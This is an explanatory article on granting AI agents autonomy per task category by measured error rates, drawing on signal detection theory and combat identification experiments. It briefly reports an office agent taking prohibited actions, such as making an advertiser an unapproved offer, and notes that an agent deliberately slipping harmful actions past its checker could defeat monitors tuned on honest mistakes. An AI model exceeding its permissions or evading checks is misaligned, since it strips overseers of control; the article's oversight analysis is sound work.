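# Granting AI autonomy by task category according to measured error rates

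## What it means to grant autonomy by task category

Granting autonomy by task category is a way of deciding which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. The organisation that runs it sorts the system's work into categories, measures the error rate in each, and lets the system act alone only where errors are rare enough given the harm they cause. Some writers call this earned or graduated autonomy. It applies mainly to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as sending email, paying out money or changing a database, rather than only answer questions.

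Each kind of work needs its own measurement. For example, a company's agent might handle 10,000 customer service tasks a month. Most are drafts of replies, some are refunds, and a few are deletions of customer records.

| Task category | Tasks a month | Task error rate | Wrong tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafts | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Refunds | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Record deletions | 100 | 10% | 10 |
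| All tasks | 10,000 | 1.45% | 145 |

A task category is a class of tasks or actions with its own error measurement and its own permission. The task error rate is the share of tasks in a category that the AI gets wrong.

One in ten of the agent's deletions removes a record that the company needed to keep. A manager who looks only at the bottom row sees an overall error rate of 1.45%, and may well let the agent act without approval. Deletions make up only 1% of the work, so they hardly affect the overall rate. If the agent got every deletion wrong, that rate would rise only to 2.35%.

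Real systems can be this uneven, even on tasks that look alike. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports how often one system completed each of 100 practical tasks. It succeeded every time with hot dogs and microwave popcorn, in 20% of attempts with bacon, and never with pizza, so testing it on popcorn would have revealed very little about how it would do with pizza.

### The loop

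The scheme runs as a loop:

1. Define the task categories.
2. Measure the task error rate in each one.
3. Set a limit for each: the highest error rate the organisation will accept there, given what errors and reviews cost.
4. Grant permission where the measured rate is under the limit, and withhold it elsewhere.
5. Monitor the rate after the grant.
6. Withdraw the permission if the rate climbs or conditions change, and measure again.

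The company in the example might let its agent send replies on its own, have a clerk approve each refund, and let the agent only propose deletions. These choices depend on the harm an error could do and whether it can be undone, as well as on the error rates. A 1% error rate might be too high for replies if a bad one could start a lawsuit, and 10% might be bearable for deletions if backups made every one reversible.

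Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the granting and withdrawing into explicit rules. Their agent holds a separate rank for each skill. It first only observes, then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces work that takes effect once a person endorses it, and at last acts alone under monitoring. The measure is the correction rate. For a window *W* of consecutive outputs,

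ρ(*W*) = (outputs in *W* that a person had to correct) ÷ (all outputs in *W*).

The first draft stage needs only a person's go-ahead. After that, a skill moves up when ρ is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person has recorded an authorisation. Where a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs must also pass it. The system automatically demotes the skill if ρ passes a second limit or new cases look too unlike the old ones, and the skill then needs a fresh authorisation to move back up.

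It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, because a permission left in place by mistake does harm, while a needless demotion mostly takes up reviewers' time. The requirement that an agent improve before it is promoted is odder. Taken literally, it means that an agent that needed no corrections from the start can never be promoted, because it cannot improve on its record. Weber and Taneja's pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per arm and an AI model as judge, measured the quality of outputs but did not test the promotion rule.

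In software engineering, the categories are kinds of code change. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a team whose agent installs minor updates to third-party code alone, because the team trusts its test suite and vulnerability scanner to catch problems. It also builds ordinary features alone but must ask about ambiguities, and it may change the login module only after a person has approved its plan. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level for one class of task when its test scores are good enough, and automatically loses it if the scores drop, for example because of a model upgrade.

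Success in one category does not justify autonomy in another. Restarting a service hundreds of times without trouble is no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys other programs depend on, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

Granting autonomy this way is more developed in theory than in practice. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which scientists build and run large computations with the help of agents. The platform's scale of autonomy includes an "autopilot" level, at which an agent acts without confirmation, but its operators have not moved any class of action to that level. They log failed runs and users' ratings to learn which classes of action succeed without correction. When they wrote the paper, they had no feedback on the agents' suggested fixes.

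### Autonomy levels and certificates

An autonomy level is how far the AI may act in a category without a person's approval, from only proposing actions to acting alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on a scale by the role left to the user, and several later papers discuss this scale. The last column here applies the scale to the refunds in the example.

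| Level | User's role | What happens with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the refund and calls on the agent for help, such as finding the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the refund and asks the clerk for guidance on the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent handles the refund and turns to the clerk only for sign-off or when it cannot continue |
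| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the refund; the clerk can read the log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same research request at each of five levels. A developer can keep a strong agent at level 2 by making it share the work with the user, or let a weak one run unattended if the job is simple enough.

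Another proposal is the autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and environment. The developer gives an outside body (a government agency, a nonprofit or a company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for changes. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate may lapse and need renewal.

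Certificates would help with the withdrawal step because they tie a permission to a particular version of the system, but they don't measure error rates. A level 3 certificate certifies that the agent will consult its user, so an agent that handles refunds badly could still hold one. A certificate also sets a single autonomy limit for the whole agent, while the company in the example needs three.

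Another proposal in the same essay, the assisted evaluation, comes closer. The tester runs the agent without help and checks whether its success rate reaches some threshold. If it does, the agent counts as level 5. If not, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 98%, the example's agent would pass alone on reply drafts and need help with refunds and deletions. This is in slight tension with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent needs less help and so gets a higher level. But that link suits category permissions, which should depend on how much help the agent needs.

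### The agent's errors and the checker's errors

Wherever the agent may not act alone, something has to stand between its proposals and their effects. A checker is a person or automatic classifier that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. Checkers make errors too, of two kinds, and the vocabulary for them comes from the study of detection. The thing to be detected is the signal. For a checker, the signal is a harmful action, here a wrong deletion. Suppose a clerk checks the month's 100 proposed deletions, of which 10 are wrong:

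| | Clerk stops the deletion | Clerk lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion is wrong (10) | Hit: 7 | Miss: 3 |
| Deletion is right (90) | False alarm: 18 | Correct rejection: 72 |

A hit is a signal detected, a miss is a signal overlooked, and a false alarm is a non-signal treated as a signal. The remaining outcome, in which the checker rightly responds that there is no signal, is traditionally called a correct rejection.

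In this table, the task error rate is 10% (10 of 100), which measures the agent's performance. The miss rate is 30% (3 of the 10 wrong deletions) and the false-alarm rate is 20% (18 of the 90 right ones), and both measure the clerk's performance. Replacing the clerk would not change the task error rate. Improving the agent would reduce the number of wrong deletions, but the clerk might be no better at spotting them. Signal detection theory further splits a checker's performance into discrimination (d′), how well the checker tells signals from non-signals, and threshold, how much evidence the checker needs before responding "signal".

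The two measurements are easy to confuse because many schemes estimate the agent's errors from the checker's decisions. The clerk in the table stopped 25 deletions, so an error rate calculated from interventions would be 25%, when the agent's true rate is 10%. If the clerk had approved everything, the calculated rate would be zero, and all ten wrong deletions would have reached the database. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that their own rule has this problem, since a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting test cases to find out whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

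Jarmak similarly argues for recording what happened after the action as well as what the reviewer decided. If reviewers approve more and more proposals unchanged but engineers also have to undo more and more of them, the agent hasn't earned more autonomy. Approval rates can also hide reviewers' corrections. If a reviewer fixes the target of every database query before approving it, the agent will have a 100% approval rate even though it got every target wrong.

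### Why the question is practical now

A person can approve every step of an agent that works for two minutes, but agents now take on far longer jobs. The nonprofit METR rates AI models by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks the models can do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

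Time horizons measure how hard a task an AI can do, not how reliably it does it. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the usual time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. An agent with a one-week horizon can therefore be expected to fail at about half of its week-long tasks.

Everyday office work shows the same gap. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* (2026) solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. For 16 of the 32 tasks it solved on some runs but not all, a failed run included an action the task prohibited. In one case, the agent made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

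Models also remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

So the same agent can warrant autonomy in one setting and close supervision in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with the degree of autonomy. When a person reviews the output before it takes effect, an unreliable agent is mostly a nuisance, which is why coding assistants have spread despite their mistakes. When the output is the final action, every failure has real consequences. The paper notes that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant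 but unacceptable on its own. The agent in the example has the same 90% success rate on deletions.

The recommendation is based on reasoning, not an experiment. It also depends on the reviewer checking reasonably well, and the clerk above missed three in ten wrong deletions. But tests in the same paper suggest that the example's concerns are realistic. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. The 1.45% figure is a poor guide to deletions for much the same reason.

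### One permission for everything, or permission by stakes

The simplest alternative is a single permission for the whole system. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes the two common extremes: access for a whole session, which nobody revisits, and confirmation of every action. In the example, full access means 145 wrong tasks a month. Full review means someone reads 10,000 items to find those 145. Reviewing only refunds and deletions requires a tenth of the reading and covers 55 of the 145 errors, including all the ones that move money or destroy data.

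A more serious alternative sorts actions by their stakes, without using error rates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests allowing low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some altogether. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also recommends treating low-stakes and high-stakes domains differently. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil use an agent's capability to set the upper limit on its autonomy, then choose a level within that limit by weighing risk, accountability and whether anyone can undo the action. For example, changes that a coding agent saves to a version-controlled repository can be undone, unlike commands sent to a chemical plant.

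Permission by stakes works from the first day, before anyone has measured anything. The current rules in *PegasusAI Studio* are of this type. Agents can freely edit files in the user's own project, but they need the user's consent each time they launch a computation. But such rules are the same for an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong and one that gets 0.05% wrong. With 900 refunds a month, a clerk has to read all of them in both cases, although the first agent makes 45 bad refunds a month and the second makes about one every two months.

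The organisation accounts for stakes when it sets each category's error limit, which is why 1% can be acceptable for reply drafts and far too high for deletions. Some actions should probably stay outside this system. Jarmak always requires a person for irreversible, far-reaching actions, partly because where failures are rare and disastrous, the agent may never perform the action often enough to prove itself reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues that a success record from inside the agent's own session can support a decision about reliability, but a claim about security needs a check the agent cannot run on itself, such as an independent audit.

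## How signal detection theory separates skill from threshold

The clerk in the deletion example stops 70% of the wrong deletions and 20% of the right ones. Both rates depend on the clerk's skill, or discrimination, and on the clerk's threshold. Signal detection theory is a mathematical model that separates skill from threshold. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the early 1950s. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to people watching for light signals against a uniform background. Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard account.

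Confusing skill with threshold can hide the cause of an error for years. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, this was unexplained until researchers found that the radiologists were partly using different thresholds. Radiologists then learned to check all images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items late in a shift have also usually changed their threshold rather than lost skill.

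### From evidence to a decision

In the model, each case gives the detector a single amount of evidence that a signal is present. Sometimes that amount is a score anyone can see, as when a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit disorder from a score of 10 or more on a checklist. For the clerk, it is a private impression of how suspicious the deletion looks.

Wrong deletions look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some look innocent, and some correct ones look suspicious. The evidence from wrong deletions (signals) and correct deletions (non-signals) therefore forms two overlapping bell curves. The detector answers "signal" when the evidence exceeds its threshold. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-signal curve above it.

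Suppose the non-signal curve has its mean at 0 and the signal curve at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Raising it to 1.5 cuts false alarms to 7%, but hits fall to 69%. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once. To improve both, the detector needs better evidence, so that the curves overlap less.

### Calculating d′ and c

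Discrimination is the distance between the two means, counted in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28, z(99%) is 2.33 and z(10%) is −1.28. A detector with 90% hits has its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the signal mean. If it also has 10% false alarms, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the non-signal mean, so the means are 2.56 apart.

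The second formula locates the threshold:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the signal and non-signal means to the threshold. A negative c means the detector readily answers "signal", and a positive c means it is reluctant to. The clerk's d′ of 1.37 and c of 0.16 indicate moderate skill and a slight reluctance to stop deletions. Published values of c may not be comparable, because some sources, such as Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, measure it from the non-signal mean instead.

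Small tests cause another problem. A clerk who catches ten wrong deletions out of ten has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. One common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to both the hits and the false alarms, and 1 to both the signals and the non-signals. The clerk's hit rate then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

### Two checkers with almost the same skill

Suppose the company can choose between two automatic checkers for its agent's deletions. Over ten months the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 100 are wrong.

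| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong deletions let through | Right deletions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced checker | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Cautious checker | 99% | 40% | 2.58 | −1.04 | 1 | 360 |

The two checkers discriminate almost equally well, but they suit different permissions. If nobody can restore a deleted record, the company may prefer the cautious checker and accept 360 needless stops. For reply drafts, where most errors do little harm, holding up 40% of the good ones would defeat the purpose of letting the agent act alone. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common signals are.

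The company may not need two products, because it can often move one checker's threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Here are some points on two such curves:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, balanced checker (d′ 2.56) | Hit rate, clerk (d′ 1.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 17% |
| 5% | 82% | 39% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% |
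| 20% | 96% | 70% |
| 40% | 99% | 87% |

Lowering the balanced checker's threshold turns it into the cautious one. The clerk can move along the lower curve by being more or less suspicious, but can't reach the upper curve that way. The area under each curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance of identifying the wrong deletion when shown one wrong and one right, which is 96.5% for the balanced checker and 83% for the clerk.

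A single accuracy figure isn't enough to justify granting permission, because it doesn't show the threshold or the mix of cases. On these 1,000 deletions, the balanced checker is right 90% of the time and the cautious checker 64%. But a checker that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, while letting all 100 wrong deletions through. If 90% of the deletions were wrong instead of 10%, the cautious checker would be more accurate, at 95% compared with the balanced checker's 90%.

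Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, corrects for the mix of cases but not for the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when language models should use a tool, where the signal is a request that calls for the tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely uses the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't. Balanced accuracy hides this difference, which matters when deciding whether to let either model act alone.

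### What moves a language model's threshold

Many automatic checkers are language models that follow written instructions, so it matters whether better instructions make them better judges. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different instructions. An unsafe request was the signal, and refusing it was a hit. The average threshold, c, was 0.30 under instructions to refuse and 0.55 under instructions to answer, and all 13 models were readier to refuse under the first. Average discrimination, d′, also varied, for example from 2.25 under instructions to rely on evidence to 2.46 under instructions to answer. That gap is nearly as large as the gap in c, but the direction of such differences varied from model to model. Clearer instructions made models refuse more without reliably improving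 their discrimination. The three most advanced models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 comparisons where a model's threshold had room to move. Attempts to shift the threshold worked reliably in all 14, but d′, the measure of skill, changed reliably in only 3. So a company that tells its checker to be stricter should mostly expect it to stop more actions, both right and wrong.

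The threshold can also change unintentionally. Dong and colleagues tested how 44 open models decide whether to use a tool in simple physical situations, such as running a humidifier in a damp room. Two releases of the same model, Mistral-Small-24B, had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral, one biased against acting and the other towards it. A model's threshold on this test did not consistently predict its threshold on other tests. Both findings are reasons to measure each task category separately, and again after an upgrade.

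### Putting a person behind an automatic checker

Organisations often have a person review what an automatic checker flags. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for aircraft cockpits, power plants and automated factories. They modelled the machine and the person as two noisy detectors whose errors partly overlap. They showed that the whole system does not perform best at the threshold designers usually pick, which gives the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. The system's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms and how much other work they have.

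To see why, suppose the clerk in the deletion example reviews the decisions of one of the two checkers, with the usual 70% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate, and that the clerk's errors are independent of the checker's. The clerk could review the deletions the checker stops and release those that look fine, or review the deletions it lets through and stop more of them.

| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
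|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced checker, clerk reviews what it stops | 63% | 2% | 2.39 |
| Cautious checker, clerk reviews what it stops | 69% | 8% | 1.91 |
| Balanced checker, clerk reviews what it lets through | 97% | 28% | 2.46 |
| Cautious checker, clerk reviews what it lets through | 99.7% | 52% | 2.70 |

The cautious checker discriminates worst in one arrangement and best in the other. Alone, it catches 99% of wrong deletions. When a clerk can overrule its stops, the pair catches 69%, because the clerk releases three in ten of the wrong deletions the checker caught. These figures don't account for workload. The cautious checker would send the clerk 459 deletions to review, compared with 180 from the balanced one, and a clerk with 459 might well read them less carefully.

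People do not necessarily adjust to an alarm's threshold. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, gave each of 60 students one of four alarms, all with a d′ of 2.32. The thresholds ranged from one that gave 91% hits and 15% false alarms to one that gave 67% hits and 3% false alarms. The students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the groups, so they checked more often when the alarm sounded more often. Checking took little effort, so it was reasonable to keep responding despite the false alarms. A wider body of evidence suggests that people do adapt. Schuler's (2024) meta-analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people follow an aid more when its answers are more often right, and cross-check it more when they are less often right.

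### How well people combine their judgement with an aid's

In principle, a person and an aid together should beat either one. If their errors are independent and they weight each other's evidence ideally, their joint discrimination is

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

so a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could reach 3.6. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. On some trials they first saw the verdict of an aid with a d′ of 3, which they knew to be right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley then compared the results with seven rules for combining two judgements.

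| Rule | How the team decides | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both parties' evidence, giving more weight to the better party | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Contingent threshold | The person lowers the threshold after a "signal" from the aid and raises it after a "no signal", by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
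| Either suffices | Answers "signal" if either party does | +0.46 |
| Better party decides | Always follows whichever party is more skilled | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | The person defers to the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54, and their accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%. But the aid alone was right 93% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. In two of the experiments, people did no better when the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Awarding points for correct answers didn't help much either.

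Bartlett and McCarley favor the explanation that people shift their threshold toward the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should. When the aid indicated a signal, the average threshold (c) was −0.54, while the ideal was −1.19. A model in which each person simply defers to the aid at some fixed rate fitted the data equally well, with rates scattered between never and always.

Later experiments found the same inefficiency in other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) found that people looking for knives in baggage X-rays with a 93% reliable aid performed closest to the coin-flip rule. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with the help of a recognition system.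 The people consistently did worse than the system alone. The inefficiency also grows as the aid improves. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People made near-ideal use of the 60% reliable aid, mainly because ignoring it was close to the best strategy.

This result complicates decisions about permissions, because giving a reviewer the last word may add errors when the agent is already more accurate than the reviewer. But the people in the dot experiments had no information that the aid lacked. A clerk who can phone the customer can get information the agent doesn't have, and so may catch errors that the agent couldn't prevent by being more careful.

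### What the theory assumes

The formulas for d′ and c assume that both bell curves are equally wide. Testing this requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than just yes-or-no ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran that test on three language models over 168,000 trials, and the assumption failed for all of them. The signal curve was wider, with the ratio of the non-signal width to the signal width between 0.52 and 0.84. Suppose the ratio for the balanced checker is 0.6. If the company lowers its threshold until it has 40% false alarms, it will catch 97% of wrong deletions instead of the predicted 99%, so nearly three times as many as predicted will get through. Its calculated d′ will also drop from 2.56 to 2.15, even though its evidence is as good as before. Measuring a checker at the threshold it will use is therefore safer.

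The theory also assumes that cases are independent and that the threshold is fixed. If an agent applies one mistaken rule to 50 records, a checker that recognises the mistake may catch all 50, and a tester who counts them as 50 separate successes will be far too confident in the checker. Landy notes that thresholds drift, even within one block of laboratory trials. A second checker also adds much less if it misses the same cases as the first. If the clerk misses every wrong deletion that the balanced checker misses, having the clerk review what the checker lets through leaves the hit rate at 90% instead of raising it to 97%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a team can beat its better member only when the correlation between the members' errors is below a limit, which is close to zero for members who are nearly perfect.

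Someone also has to know which cases really were signals. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that standard theory sorts every case as either signal or noise. But whether a refund was justified can be a matter of opinion, and auditors get some cases wrong even when there is a right answer. Suppose an auditor mislabels 5% of the 900 right deletions as wrong. The balanced checker will correctly let most of those 45 through, but the auditor will count them as misses. The checker's measured hit rate will fall from 90% to 65%, and an organisation might withdraw a permission because of the auditor's mistakes.

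Signal detection theory assumes that the two curves stay fixed while the detector chooses a threshold. That is reasonable for tumours, which don't adapt to the radiologist. But a fraudster who learns what a refund checker looks for can make false claims look more like honest ones, which moves the signal curve towards the non-signal curve. If it moves by one standard deviation, the balanced checker's hit rate drops from 90% to 61%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A company that tracked only how many honest claims it stopped would not notice the change. Similarly, if an agent tries to get a harmful action past its checker, a d′ measured on honest mistakes can greatly overstate the checker's ability to detect deliberate ones.

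## What combat identification experiments found

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friend, enemy or neutral. Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Armies then worked on electronic aids for telling friends from enemies, and psychologists tested how people use an aid that is usually right.

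Like a soldier using a combat identification aid, someone who supervises an AI agent with an automatic checker must decide within limited time how far to trust a machine's answer, and cannot undo some of the results. In the combat experiments, unless stated otherwise, the signal is an enemy. A hit is shooting an enemy, a miss is failing to shoot one, and a false alarm is shooting a friend.

### "Friend" and "unknown"

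Most of the experiments imitate the Individual Combat Identification System, which the US Army was developing for foot soldiers around 2000. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, describes how it works:

1. The soldier aims at a target, and a laser on the rifle sends a coded query.
2. If the target wears a working transponder on the helmet, the transponder sends back a coded radio signal.
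3. The soldier gets the answer "friend" if a valid signal arrives, and "unknown" if none does.

A larger version, the Battlefield Combat Identification System, works between ground vehicles up to 5.5 kilometres apart and takes less than a second, according to Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011).

A "friend" result is trustworthy because an enemy would have to fake an encrypted signal to trigger it. An "unknown" result is much less informative, because the target could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally with different equipment, or a friend with a flat battery or a broken antenna. Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware was nearly 99% reliable, but a friend who never received a transponder would still show up as "unknown". Aircraft identification has the same gap, which mattered when American Patriot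 missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Each answer therefore has its own reliability. Suppose a soldier's area contains 60 friends, 30 enemies and 10 civilians, and 90% of the friends have working transponders.

| Aid's answer | Friends | Enemies | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friend" (54 people) | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| "Unknown" (46 people) | 6 | 30 | 10 |

The "friend" response is always correct. A soldier who took "unknown" to mean "enemy" would be wrong about 16 of 46 people, or 35%. That error rate depends on who is in the area. If there were 10 enemies instead of 30, and everyone else stayed the same, most of the "unknown" people would be friends or civilians, even though the equipment worked just as well.

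Neither system recommends shooting. The designers left that decision to soldiers, who have to combine the system's answer with whatever else they can see. The experiments tested how well people do this.

### Misuse and disuse

Researchers call relying on an automated aid too much misuse, and relying on it too little disuse. *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) measured both. The researchers showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Some slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and any soldier counted as the signal. An automatic detector helped the students, and the researchers varied its accuracy, which was about 60% in the least reliable version.

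The students erred on 27% of the trials where the aid was wrong (misuse) and on 13% of the trials where it was right (disuse). According to Kogler, misuse exceeded disuse even with the least reliable aid, and the students did not seem especially sensitive to the aid's reliability.

The gap between 27% and 13% is weaker evidence of excessive trust than it looks, because anyone who gives an aid any weight will tend to show more misuse than disuse on this measure. Suppose the students copied the aid on a random 14% of trials and judged the rest themselves, with a 15% error rate. They would err on 13% of trials where the aid was right and 27% where it was wrong, which matches the results. But copying the aid 14% of the time is far too little if the aid is right more often than the student.

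The insensitivity to reliability is harder to explain away. Students had good reason to follow the most reliable aid and to ignore the one that was 60% reliable, so the two groups should have behaved very differently.

### Soldiers firing live ammunition

Kogler studied the question at a firing range, where twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Targets in standard US Army camouflage were friends, and targets in Vietnam-era "tiger stripe" camouflage were enemies. Each run had five friends and ten enemies, and each target stayed up for three to four seconds or until a bullet hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and as few friends as possible.

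Each soldier completed nine runs wearing goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The soldier had either no aid, an aid that was "60% reliable" or one that was "100% reliable", and knew the aid's reliability before each run. To use the aid, the soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Friends shot, 100% aid |
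|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| All runs | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 180 (21%) | 0 of 180 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, and the 60% aid cut it by more than half. Neither made the soldiers significantly worse at shooting enemies. They missed about 13% of enemies with no aid, 12% with the 60% aid and 9% with the perfect one. The average time to the first shot was 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without. Kogler had expected the aid to slow the soldiers down, since using it took 1.9 seconds on average, but they apparently decided faster once they had an answer.

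"60% reliable" refers only to how often the aid recognized friends. In each run, it identified three of the five friends and gave "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. So "friend" was always right, and "unknown" meant an enemy in 10 of 12 cases. A soldier who treated every "unknown" as an enemy would have classified 13 of the 15 targets correctly, or 87%.

Kogler concluded that soldiers who could barely see relied too much on the imperfect aid and shot friends because the headset labeled them "unknown". The raw results suggest a milder reading. No soldier shot more than two friends in any run with the 60% aid, and nobody shot a friend when the aid marked every friend. The 38 friends they shot were therefore probably all among the 72 that the aid had failed to mark.

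| Light through goggles | Share of friends shot, no aid | Share of unmarked friends shot, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 71% |
| All runs | 46% | 53% |

On this reading, the imperfect aid protected the friends it marked, and those it didn't mark were in only slightly more danger than friends facing a soldier with no aid. With only 12 soldiers, that difference could easily be chance. The soldiers could also have been sensibly readier to fire at "unknown" targets, because friends made up only a sixth of those but a third of all targets.

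The soldiers relied on the aid more when they could see less. After each run, they estimated how much of their decision had come from their own vision. The average was a little over half with the clearest goggles and under a fifth with the darkest. They reported relying on the 60% aid nearly as much as on the perfect one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Soldiers also differed widely. Over three runs without an aid, one soldier shot 14 of 15 friends and another shot 1 of 15, although all 12 soldiers had qualified as marksmen or better. If people who approve an AI agent's actions vary anywhere near this much, an organisation needs to measure each person's error rate separately.

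### Whether it helps to know how reliable the aid is

Kogler told every soldier how reliable the aid was, so the firing-range results can't show whether that information helped. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this by having 24 people do a simulated combat identification task, both on their own and with aids of different reliability. Only half of them knew how reliable the aids were.

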